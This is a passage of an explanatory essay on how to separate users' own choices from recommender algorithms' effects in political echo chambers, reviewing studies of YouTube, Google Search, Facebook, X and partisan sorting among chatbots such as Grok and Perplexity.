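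When users chose for themselves, Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than others. The difference disappeared when users followed rules instead. Brown and colleagues concluded that the mild echo chambers they found came mainly from user behaviour. A blog post about the study, *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), made the stronger claim that users were "largely responsible" for them.

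The result looks more like the interaction in the two-by-two example. Brown and colleagues also found that the video someone was watching strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations, regardless of who was watching. A Republican who clicked a conservative video therefore got more conservative recommendations. The gap needed both the clicks and a recommender that responded to them. If YouTube had recommended random videos, Republicans' choices could not have changed what it offered next. The test detected no gap from personalisation based on past viewing, but attributing the gap to users alone leaves out the recommender's response to their clicks.

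Recommendations also became narrower the longer people followed them, and moved towards moderately conservative content whatever the user's party. This would make the system contribution positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats, and an average over both could be near zero. The blog post's suggestion that the algorithm "tends to reinforce initial beliefs" does not fit Democrats, whose recommendations moved to the right. Brown and colleagues found no sign that users of either party were moving towards increasingly extreme material on their own side. Their participants were a convenience sample who completed a single session, and although the paper is new, the recommendations it analyses are six years old.

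### What people saw and chose on Google Search

Search engines differ from feeds because the user begins with a question. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the results pages they saw. The version published in 2023 covered 275 participants in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University. The researchers scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

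| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in search results was less than a third of the gap in overall visits, and statistical controls for age, other characteristics and search terms largely explained it. Robertson and colleagues took this to mean that users' own choices mattered more than Google's selection. The study is useful because it records both what people were offered and what they clicked. But nobody changed the search engine, so the study cannot show how the results would have differed under a different ranking. A small difference between the parties could also hide a skew that affected both.

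Controlling for the search words also attributes the partisan results of a partisan query to the user. This is reasonable for testing whether Google personalises results by party, but if the search engine suggested the query, the software contributed to those results.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues controlled the recommender by running their experiments on a site they built to look like YouTube, rather than on YouTube itself. They collected real videos and recommendations about gun control and the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A balanced algorithm offered two videos from each side. A slanted algorithm offered three from the same side as the previous video and one from the other side. A fourth experiment assigned participants fixed sequences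 of videos. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

The slant would affect even a person who clicked at random. After a liberal starting video, the first choice would be liberal 75 percent of the time. A conservative choice reverses the slant, so the chance of a liberal choice would fall to 62.5 percent for the second video, about 56 percent for the third and 53 percent for the fourth. The average is 62 percent, compared with 50 percent on the balanced version, so the slanted algorithm contributes about 12 points.

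People with conservative views on the issue moved the full 12 points in their own direction, while those with liberal views moved only 6. Under both algorithms, both groups chose videos from their own side more often than random clicking would have produced, by 4.1 to 5.3 points. Taste therefore added about the same amount with either one, whereas in the two-by-two example it added much more on the personalised feed. One would expect this when sessions averaged 23 minutes and the algorithm considered only the last video. A recommender that learned from months of clicks would have more opportunity to amplify taste.

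The balanced algorithm is a clear reference system, and random assignment makes the comparison sound. However, Liu and colleagues deliberately made the slant stronger than the one they found on YouTube, so the 12 points do not estimate YouTube's own contribution. They also kept the supply of videos fixed, whereas creators on YouTube may make more of whatever the recommender favours. Liu and colleagues describe this omission as a shortcoming of nearly all research on YouTube.

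### Effects on exposure and effects on opinion

Changing what people see does not necessarily change what they think, so an experiment can find a large system contribution and no effect on opinion. In 2020 researchers tested whether a chronological feed would reduce polarization over political issues, a hypothesis Iyer lists in the primer on the Meta studies. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a New York University research centre, reports that the feed did not significantly reduce this polarization or change people's dislike of the other party or their political knowledge.

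Reducing like-minded content by a third also had no measurable effect on the eight political attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues tested, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations in any of these attitudes. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups, such as the most partisan users, was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

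Liu and colleagues could reliably detect opinion changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the effects they estimated were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in one of their minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted algorithm made conservatives' opinions about 0.03 more conservative and those of moderates who started with a conservative video about 0.05 more so. In the fourth experiment, watching increasingly extreme videos rather than videos of constant extremity made no difference to participants' opinions. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the surveys could detect persuasion.

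These results are evidence against the idea that a recommender quickly turns ordinary users into extremists, at least on Facebook in 2020 or over a single viewing session. Feeds can still influence exposure, since all of these experiments changed what people saw or watched. Opinions about American parties and well-known issues are hard to change in a few months. Politics was a small part of the feed, and people also hear about it from friends and television.

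Messing cites an argument by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham that the data from the 2020 experiments were too noisy to detect small effects that might compound over time. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that removing like-minded content might reduce polarization less than adding it would increase it, and they chose removal for ethical reasons. A later experiment on X bears on this asymmetry because it switched users in both directions. The participants had also used Facebook's ranked feed before the experiment there, many of them for years, so any effects it had already had on their opinions and choice of friends were present in both groups.

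## When the recommender has already shaped what users prefer

Subtracting a user's preferences from what the user sees isolates the recommender's effect only if the recommender hasn't already shaped those preferences. The conservative user's feed, for example, is 80 percent conservative with ranking and 78 percent in chronological order, so the measured system contribution is 2 points. But the chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows, and the user may have found some of those accounts through the ranked feed or the platform's account suggestions. Suppose that without either, the user would have followed accounts whose posts were 70 percent conservative. The software has then added 10 points in total, but the subtraction counts 8 of them as the user's taste.

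Recommenders also shape watch histories and likes, and they may shape tastes too, if people grow fond of what they often see. Switching the recommender off, as the 2020 Facebook experiment did, can't undo this earlier influence, so to measure it researchers also have to switch the recommender on for people who haven't been using it.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did both. In the summer of 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited active American users of X and paid them to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked For You feed or the Following feed, which then listed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. YouGov's software assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. X was not involved, because any user could switch between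 the feeds.

About three quarters of the participants had been using For You, the default, and the rest had chosen Following. The study therefore measures the effect of turning the algorithm off among 3,759 people and the effect of turning it on among 1,206.

| | Chronological throughout | Turned algorithm on | Algorithm throughout | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican priorities (inflation, immigration, crime) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
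| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect in every row of the table, while turning it off had no significant effect in any row. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Turning it off moved people 0.017 standard deviations in the same direction. The margin of error allows for a liberal shift of at most about 0.03, so noisy data alone doesn't explain the missing reverse effect.

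Neither change affected people's party identification or their affective polarization, the difference between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one. The estimate for turning the algorithm on was −0.004 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about current events are easier to change.

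They attribute the lack of a reverse effect mainly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users unfamiliar conservative activists, some users follow them, and the activists' posts keep appearing if those users return to the chronological feed. People who turned the algorithm on did follow more conservative accounts, especially activists, while turning it off didn't change whom people followed. This might also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they replaced Facebook's ranked feed in 2020.

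Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each of some participants' feeds, so they could check how the algorithm had changed the chronological feed itself. Among people who started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed by 9 points, from about 15 to 24 percent. The usual method of comparing the same person's two feeds misses this part of the effect, and it gave a difference of only 2.9 points in conservative posts.

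The direction of the 9-point estimate is more reliable than its size. Its 95 percent interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5, and only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the table, because 3.7 extra people in every 100 following a conservative account could not add 9 points to the average feed, even if they saw only posts from such accounts. People who already followed conservative accounts may have added more of them, or chance may have inflated the estimate.

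No participant turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist rests on a comparison between different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they acknowledge that a trait like the desire for control could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. Many of the chronological users had probably also used For You before, since it was the default, so the experiment may understate the effect of a first exposure.

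### A feed that moves both sides to the right

An echo chamber would make each side's feed more congenial. X's algorithm moved both sides' feeds in the same direction, as the conservative share of political posts shows:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% | +3.9 points |
| Republicans and Independents | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 points |

The system contribution for Democrats was therefore −3.9 points. For conservatives it was probably positive but small, though the 1.8-point figure also includes Independents, some of whom lean left. The gap between the two groups' feeds narrowed from 47 to 45 points. By this measure the algorithm slightly reduced political sorting, and a researcher looking only for echo chambers could miss that it had moved the whole platform to the right.

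Activists' posts are an exception. The algorithm raised their share of the feed by 5.9 percentage points, and in both groups the increase was larger for activists on the users' own side. It also cut posts from news organisations by 58 percent. This shift from news towards activists users already agreed with is closer to the usual idea of an echo chamber.

Most of the change in opinions was among Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, even though their feeds had changed more. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare groups reliably, but if the difference is real, the two groups' opinions moved slightly apart while their feeds became slightly more alike.

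It isn't clear why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that it promoted highly engaging content, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. That fits Quattrociocchi's explanation better than one based on Musk's politics, but we can't tell from the experiment which is correct.

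### Suggestions of whom to follow

A platform can also directly change whom people follow by suggesting accounts. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) used Twitter's launch of "Who to Follow" at the end of July 2010 as a natural experiment. Users created an average of 7.7 million new ties a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after the rollout. No other major Twitter product came out at the time, so the feature probably caused about 1.8 million ties a day, or roughly one new tie in five. The most popular accounts gained the most followers. Su, Sharma and Goel left the effect on the diversity of users' information to later research.

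The feature mostly suggested friends of friends. In a simplified version, the software picks a random account that the user follows, then suggests a random account that the first one follows. On Coleman's index, these suggestions score the square of what the existing ties score, so in the invented 700/300 network they would score 0.11 instead of 0.33. If the existing ties scored 0.9, the suggestions would score 0.81.

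Such suggestions make a user's network less congenial if the user would otherwise have kept choosing new contacts as one-sidedly as before, but more congenial if they would otherwise have met people at random.

This calculation assumes that users accept suggestions regardless of whose account is suggested. But Twitter's suggestions also named mutual contacts, and *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025), a field experiment, found that this kind of cue affects whom people follow. The researchers followed people on social media from an account they controlled, and randomly varied whether each person already had a tie to one of that account's followers. People with a mutual connection were 35 percent more likely to follow back, and comparisons with the control conditions showed that the visible cue caused the increase. A researcher who saw only the resulting ties could easily mistake this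 effect for a preference for similar people.

Before the 2022 American midterm elections, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues created 20 automated Twitter accounts for *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024). Each account began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed every account that Who to Follow suggested, and the others followed accounts that their existing friends had retweeted. The researchers compared both groups with real followers of the same candidates. The table gives the share of followed accounts that leaned towards the first candidate's party.

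| First candidate | Accepted suggestions | Followed retweeted accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Republican | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |

Accepting suggestions produced the least congenial networks, and the difference was very large for the accounts that began with a Republican. These networks were also denser, meaning that more of the followed accounts followed each other. The denser networks were more politically mixed, even though some researchers treat density as a sign of an echo chamber.

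The 19.6 percent figure is shaky because it averages only five accounts, two of which followed more left-leaning than right-leaning users. The accounts also accepted every suggestion, whereas a real conservative would presumably favor the conservative ones. Real followers fell between the two sets of automated accounts, as one would expect if people use both routes. The audit still suggests that Twitter's suggestions weren't the main source of one-sided networks in 2022, but it provides little evidence about how suggestions and users' choices combine.

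Simulations can vary how sorted a network is before a recommender starts suggesting contacts. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, simulated 400 people who follow one another and influence one another's opinions, with and without a recommender. Each accepted suggestion replaced a random existing contact. They measured echo chambers by the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of those they followed.

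Every recommender tested raised this correlation when more than half of people shared their community's opinion and many ties still crossed between communities. One typical recommender raised it by 0.02 to 0.08 in these cases, depending on how opinions spread. It barely changed the correlation when the communities were already separate, and lowered it slightly when neighbours had little in common to begin with. It therefore increased sorting mainly when communities were already partly sorted.

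The increase was far larger, 0.42 to 0.76, when people tended to drop the contacts they disagreed with most instead of random ones. But ties in this simulation change only when somebody accepts a suggestion, so the version without a recommender has no unfollowing. Comparing the two versions therefore attributes the effect of users' choices about whom to drop to the recommender.

Suggestions can also change how visible each side is. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) simulated Who to Follow on networks of 2,000 people with a majority and a minority. Minority accounts tended to be underrepresented near the top of the rankings when members of the majority preferred one another, and overrepresented when the majority preferred the minority. On a mostly left-leaning platform whose left-leaning users favour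 one another, right-leaning accounts that make up 30 percent of users might get less than 30 percent of the top places.

The type of recommendation may determine when an excess shows up. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) used simulations to compare software that recommends posts close to the user's own opinion with software that recommends people who share the user's contacts. They measured sorting with an index of the same form as Coleman's. When social influence and unfollowing were about equally strong, opinion-based recommendations sorted the network before opinions across the population split into camps. With contact-based recommendations, the split typically came first. A single measurement could therefore show a large excess on one platform and a small one on another, even if both were heading for the same result. *A survey on the impacts of recommender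 systems* (2024) includes another simulation, in which recommenders increase polarization but hinder echo chambers.

### A loop between clicks and feeds

The feed may also change what people like, one click at a time. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, model this as a cycle:

1. The system shows the user the five items with the highest predicted interest.
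2. The user clicks each item with a probability that depends on the user's interest in it, 50 percent at an interest of 0 and 73 percent at an interest of 1.
3. Interest in a clicked item goes up by a small step, such as 0.01, and interest in an item the user ignored goes down by the same amount.
4. The system updates its predictions from the clicks and chooses the next five.

Suppose a user clicks 55 percent of conservative posts. Out of 100 such posts, the 55 clicked raise the user's interest and the other 45 lower it, for a net gain of 0.1, which raises the click rate to about 57 percent. The next 100 posts therefore raise the interest by more. After roughly 500 posts, the average user who started at 55 percent would click about 90 percent of conservative posts. As the interest grows, the system also shows more of these posts and fewer of any other kind.

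A user with no initial preference clicks half of the conservative posts, so on average their preference doesn't shift. But a few extra clicks by chance can shift it in one direction, and the feedback loop then pushes it further that way. Two equally indifferent people could end up with opposite tastes. A researcher who then measured and subtracted those tastes would be subtracting an effect of the loop.

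Four of the five systems that Jiang and colleagues simulated soon narrowed the list to about five items, and the systems with perfect knowledge of the user did so fastest. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still drifted to extremes, though much more slowly, so the recommender doesn't cause all of the drift in this model.

The proof that interests must run to an extreme rests on three assumptions. Each showing of an item must, on average, raise interest that is already high and lower interest that is already low. The same items must keep being shown forever. Interest in one item must not depend on interest in another or on anything outside the feed, such as friends or television.

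Many people get tired of a topic instead, and the model can represent this with a negative step, where a click lowers interest. Jiang and colleagues drew the steps in their simulation at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so about half were negative. A user who often clicks an item with a negative step loses interest in it, and a user who ignores it regains interest, so the click rate settles near 50 percent. Jiang and colleagues' claim that interest runs to an extreme for every item therefore can't be right.

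A steady supply of new items can also prevent the drift, because the system can then limit how often it shows each one. This would work for films or songs but would help less with politics, where each day's new posts fall into the same categories, such as "conservative posts."

*Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) adds random shifts in users' interests to this kind of model and derives the conditions under which a loop still arises. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, add confirmation bias, so that users respond more favourably to items that fit their existing tastes, and conclude that narrowing is inevitable. Their proof that recommendations become less diverse leaves out social contacts and the general tendency to rate items generously or harshly. Their proof that two users become more alike assumes that both already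 lean strongly enough towards the same category, and that category must be the largest for the process to continue.

If Tang and colleagues are right about the outcome, each user's feed would become narrower, but the feeds would also become more similar to one another. The excess over chance that the test measures could then shrink to zero even as each user saw less and less variety.

The evidence on whether real interests behave like this is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens, where the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time, and three studies of online news that found evidence against narrowing. The X experiment is also evidence against an unlimited loop. People who had been on the algorithmic feed before the study, many of them presumably for years, had views very close to those of people who had used it for only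 seven weeks. On Republican priorities the figures were 43.3 and 42.5 percent, and on Zelensky 41.0 and 40.9 percent. If each week of exposure had pushed opinions further, the long-term users should have been well to the right of the newcomers. The two groups initially chose different feeds, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the effect on average opinion seems to appear quickly and then level off.

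### Data from before the first exposure

The best time to record preferences that the software hasn't influenced is before a person's first visit. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain that the X experiment provides no information about people new to the platform.

Twitter has run an experiment on new users, though it wasn't about politics. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) sampled 4.2 million people who joined in 2016 and found about 500,000 for whom Twitter could produce sufficiently varied suggestions. During sign-up, these people saw either the standard list of suggestions or 20 accounts from one, two or three clusters. A cluster was a group of accounts with similar followers, as a circle of friends might have.

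About 2 percent of the eligible users followed all 20 suggested accounts. Among them, the accounts followed by the one-cluster group were 64 percent more similar to each other than those followed by the three-cluster group, and the gap lasted. Among users who followed 30 accounts, a mixture of suggestions and their own choices, the groups hardly differed. Suggestions on the first day can therefore have a lasting effect, but perhaps mainly on people who accept all of them.

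In a political version, researchers could survey people about their opinions and the accounts they want to follow before showing them any feed. They could then randomly assign people to a ranked or chronological feed and to personalised or non-personalised suggestions, making four groups. After a year, they could compare the groups' chronological feeds to see how much of each follow list the software had produced. In the opening example, this comparison would recover the 8 points that the subtraction misses. Then switching half of each group to the other feed would provide the on-then-off test that the X experiment lacks.

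Click records are a poor substitute for such an experiment. Su, Sharma and Goel note that people who click "Follow" on a suggestion might have found the account anyway, so counting clicks can overstate the software's effect. It can also understate the effect, because someone may notice a suggestion and follow the account later in some other way.

New users' opinions may already reflect other platforms, or friends who repeat what they saw on this one, so data from their first day predate only this platform's recommender. A new account also can't start free of influence, because a chronological feed is empty until the user follows somebody. Researchers would have to choose a starting point, such as the user's imported phone contacts, which would become part of the reference system. People who join a long-established platform today may also differ from those who joined ten years ago. And unless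 the company cooperates, outsiders would have to find people who are about to sign up, which is much harder than recruiting existing users through a polling panel.

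## How users sort themselves among chatbots

Someone who follows 200 accounts on X has 200 ties, and a researcher can try to work out which way each account leans. A chatbot user isn't in contact with another person, so the test needs a different definition of a tie. The simplest is the user's choice of chatbot. Someone who uses Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a tie to Grok, and researchers can count such ties as they count friendships or follows.

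Researchers have to assign a chatbot a political side before they can classify a user's tie to it as same-side. They can use the slant of its answers or the politics of its other users, but these may give different results. Two Republicans who use the same chatbot usually never meet, so they are more like readers of the same newspaper than like friends.

A user's tie to a chatbot can be very weak. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that 76.8 percent of the users had called on it only once. Counting each request as a tie gives someone who asks fifty questions fifty times the weight of someone who asks one, but counting each user once gives a one-time user the same weight as a daily user.

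### A choice between two fact-checking bots

An experiment avoids this problem if each participant chooses one bot and keeps it. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT 5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Each of 293 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender and party, picked one bot to check eight political headlines.

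The menu listed examples of the outlets each bot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right one. It did not call either bot liberal or conservative.

| Participants | Chose the left bot | Chose the right bot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Both sides preferred their own bot, but the size of the excess over the baseline depends on which baseline is used. The next table gives Coleman's index, the excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess, for three baselines.

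| Baseline | Left bot's expected share | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss between the bots | 50% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Each bot's overall share | 61 to 70% | 0.63 to 0.71 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
| The choices of moderates | 75.4% | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Conservatives made up 36.2 percent of participants. The second row gives ranges because the left bot's overall share depends on how the rest divided between liberals and moderates. That share would be 61 percent if nearly all the rest were moderates and 70 percent if nearly all were liberals. A higher share lowers the liberals' score and raises the conservatives'.

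Liberals seem far more sorted than conservatives when the baseline is a coin toss, but that baseline ignores the left bot's greater overall popularity. A liberal who picked the left bot was partly doing what most people did, while a conservative who picked the right bot was going against the majority. The coin-toss baseline therefore overstates sorting among liberals and understates it among conservatives.

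The coin toss is still a useful baseline because He and colleagues ran a companion experiment that worked much like one. Its 412 participants used both bots in random order, checking four headlines with each, so half of every partisan's checks came from the bot on their own side. When users chose freely, that share was 88.8 percent for liberals and 64.2 percent for conservatives, about 39 and 14 points higher. Each bot's overall share is a better baseline for testing whether liberals and conservatives chose differently, because it accounts for how popular each bot was. But it depends partly on the participants' own politics. In a sample of only liberals, the left bot's share would be 88.8 percent and liberals' excess over that baseline would be zero.

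If moderates had no political reason to prefer either bot, their choices show how attractive the left one was for other reasons, such as familiar or trusted outlets. Liberals chose the right bot a little less than half as often as moderates did (11.2 against 24.6 percent), and conservatives chose the left bot a little less than half as often (35.8 against 75.4 percent). Measured against moderates, liberals and conservatives were about equally sorted.

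However, people who call themselves moderate may still choose for political reasons. Breitbart and Newsmax, both on the right bot's list, might put off a moderate more than The Guardian does, and a milder list might have divided the moderates more evenly. The sample also included only about 106 conservatives, so the margin of error on their 64.2 percent is about 9 points either way, and their coin-toss score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.47.

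Sorting made only a small difference to what participants believed. They rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after using a bot. Among those who had chosen their bot, trust rose by an average of 1.09 points when it correctly called a headline true and fell by 0.85 when it correctly called one false. When everyone used both bots, the changes were 0.93 and 0.78. How far a participant felt from the bot politically mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from the participant's views.

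Trust in a true headline also fell, by 1.02 points, when a chosen bot wrongly called it false. Across the two experiments, the right-leaning bot labelled 80 to 86 percent of true headlines correctly, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left-leaning bot. Conservatives who picked the right-leaning bot were therefore somewhat more likely to lose trust in accurate news.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

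On X, users choose for themselves which bot to ask, rather than being assigned one in an experiment. They can reply to a post and tag either Grok or the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, to ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a revised version of the paper from September 2026 counts 1,555,275 requests and finds the same split.

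The comparison is more informative than data on Grok alone. If 60 percent of Grok's requesters were Republican, the reason might be that Republicans liked Grok, that X had more Republicans, or that Republicans on X were more inclined to check posts. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know the politics of everyone on X who might have asked. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that Republicans were not meaningfully over-represented among X users. But its data are from before Grok was available in X's replies, and people who request fact-checks may differ from other users.

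When two bots operate on the same platform, such as X, the requests to both can serve as the pool. Anything that draws Republicans to X, or makes them more likely to ask a bot, raises the Republican share for both bots, so it cannot make one bot's requesters mostly Republican and the other's mostly Democratic.

Suppose that X users make 100 requests, 80 to Grok and 20 to Perplexity, and that Republicans make 52 of the Grok requests and 8 of the Perplexity requests. Republicans then send 87 percent of their requests to Grok, against a baseline of 80 percent, for a score of 0.33. Democrats send 30 percent of theirs to Perplexity, against a baseline of 20 percent, for a score of 0.13. But Democrats still send 70 percent of their requests to Grok, so a bot that gets most of its requests from one party may also be the one the other party uses most.

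Grok is easier to reach than Perplexity, though, because it is X's own assistant, and someone who knows of only one bot will presumably tag Grok. This draws members of both parties to Grok, so by itself it would explain a difference in volume but not a partisan split. It could contribute to the split if, for example, Democrats on X were more likely to have heard of Perplexity. Wack and Warren also note that at busy times Grok now replies only to paying subscribers, who may differ politically from other users.

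Public requests to a chatbot aren't always sincere questions. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and it labeled 24.4 percent as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users tag the bot to mock the person who wrote the post. They might choose a bot for how its reply will affect an audience, not because they trust it.

The choice of bot affected the answer. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Yet both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Republicans who preferred Grok were not using a bot that generally favored their side.

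### Reputation and slant

The chatbot's name seems to account for part of the sorting. Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks from either Grok or Perplexity shifted people's beliefs. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

Republicans who favoured Grok on X were probably responding to Musk and to xAI's promotion of Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, more than to its answers. At about the same time, Americans in a study of the major models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the study's researchers. The version they rated may not have been the one that replied on X.

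Musk has also tried to make Grok's answers match its reputation. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the response idiotic, and a new version released the next day named low birth rates. When Brookings gave Grok two political quizzes, Grok had moved to the right on one but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

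Truth Search, Truth Social's chatbot, has a conservative brand and cited only conservative-leaning sources, but its quiz answers placed it on the left, probably because it runs on Perplexity's software. Conservatives on Truth Social may therefore be using much the same technology that Republicans on X tend to pass over for Grok. A conservative's tie to Truth Search counts as same-side if the chatbot is labeled by its brand, but cross-side if it is labeled by its quiz answers. In a feed with thousands of accounts, a few wrong labels would shrink the excess of same-side ties only slightly, but with two or three chatbots a single label can reverse the result.

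The labels also go out of date. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that each of six assistants had its own political alignment, which could change from one version to the next. Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that, before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. The researchers used the interface for software developers, and the consumer apps refused to choose, so the results reflect the underlying models more than what most users see.

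### Most chatbot users share one chatbot

In the population as a whole, political sorting among chatbots can only be limited, because one chatbot is so dominant. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half of Americans used chatbots and 44 percent used ChatGPT. About a quarter used Gemini, and about one in ten or fewer used Grok or Claude. Nearly nine in ten chatbot users therefore used ChatGPT. If chatbot users were evenly divided between left and right, and everyone on one side used ChatGPT, about three quarters of the other side would have to use it too.

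Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues, by contrast, had to choose between two unfamiliar bots with openly partisan sources and no default. The Pew figures may also miss some sorting, because many people use several chatbots. A conservative who asks ChatGPT for recipes and Grok about immigration counts as a user of both. To detect this sorting, a survey would have to ask people which chatbot they use for politics. Probably few people use one for that, since only 13 percent of adults said they used chatbots to get news.

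Democrats and Republicans may also differ in whether they use AI at all. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that in Gallup's panel of American workers, 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025. The gap was smaller in spring 2024, when the figures were 13.2 and 9.6 percent. If the panel had equal numbers from each party, Democrats would make up about 55 percent of the frequent users, which would give them a score of only 0.11.

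Like the conservative's choice of fishing accounts, even this small excess mostly reflects shared activities rather than politics. The gap vanished once Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, industry and occupation. In their survey data, college graduates gave 57 percent of the responses from Democrats and 30 percent of those from Republicans, and graduates are more likely to hold jobs in which AI is useful.

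Gallup asked about AI in general, so these results don't show whether education and work also explain who picks Grok or Perplexity. They could explain some of it, since an employer may choose one chatbot for a whole office. In friendship research, this is called a meeting bias rather than a preference.

A high score for the choice of chatbot does not show whether the chatbot personalises its answers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the left bot used the same instructions and the same list of sources for everyone who picked it, and liberals still scored 0.78 against a coin-toss baseline. Conversely, if every American used only ChatGPT, the score would be zero, even if ChatGPT's memory led it to give liberals and conservatives different answers to the same question.

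## Whether a chatbot's answers move toward the user

Two people who both use ChatGPT have made the same choice of chatbot, but its memory may lead to different answers to the same question. To test whether those answers lean toward each user, a researcher can use the same model's answer without knowledge of the user as the baseline. The excess is then the movement toward the user's side:

movement toward the user = side × (average slant with knowledge of the user − average slant without it)

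Slant is positive when an answer favours Republicans and negative when it favours Democrats. Side is +1 for a Republican user and −1 for a Democrat, so a positive result means information about the user made the answer more favourable to their party.

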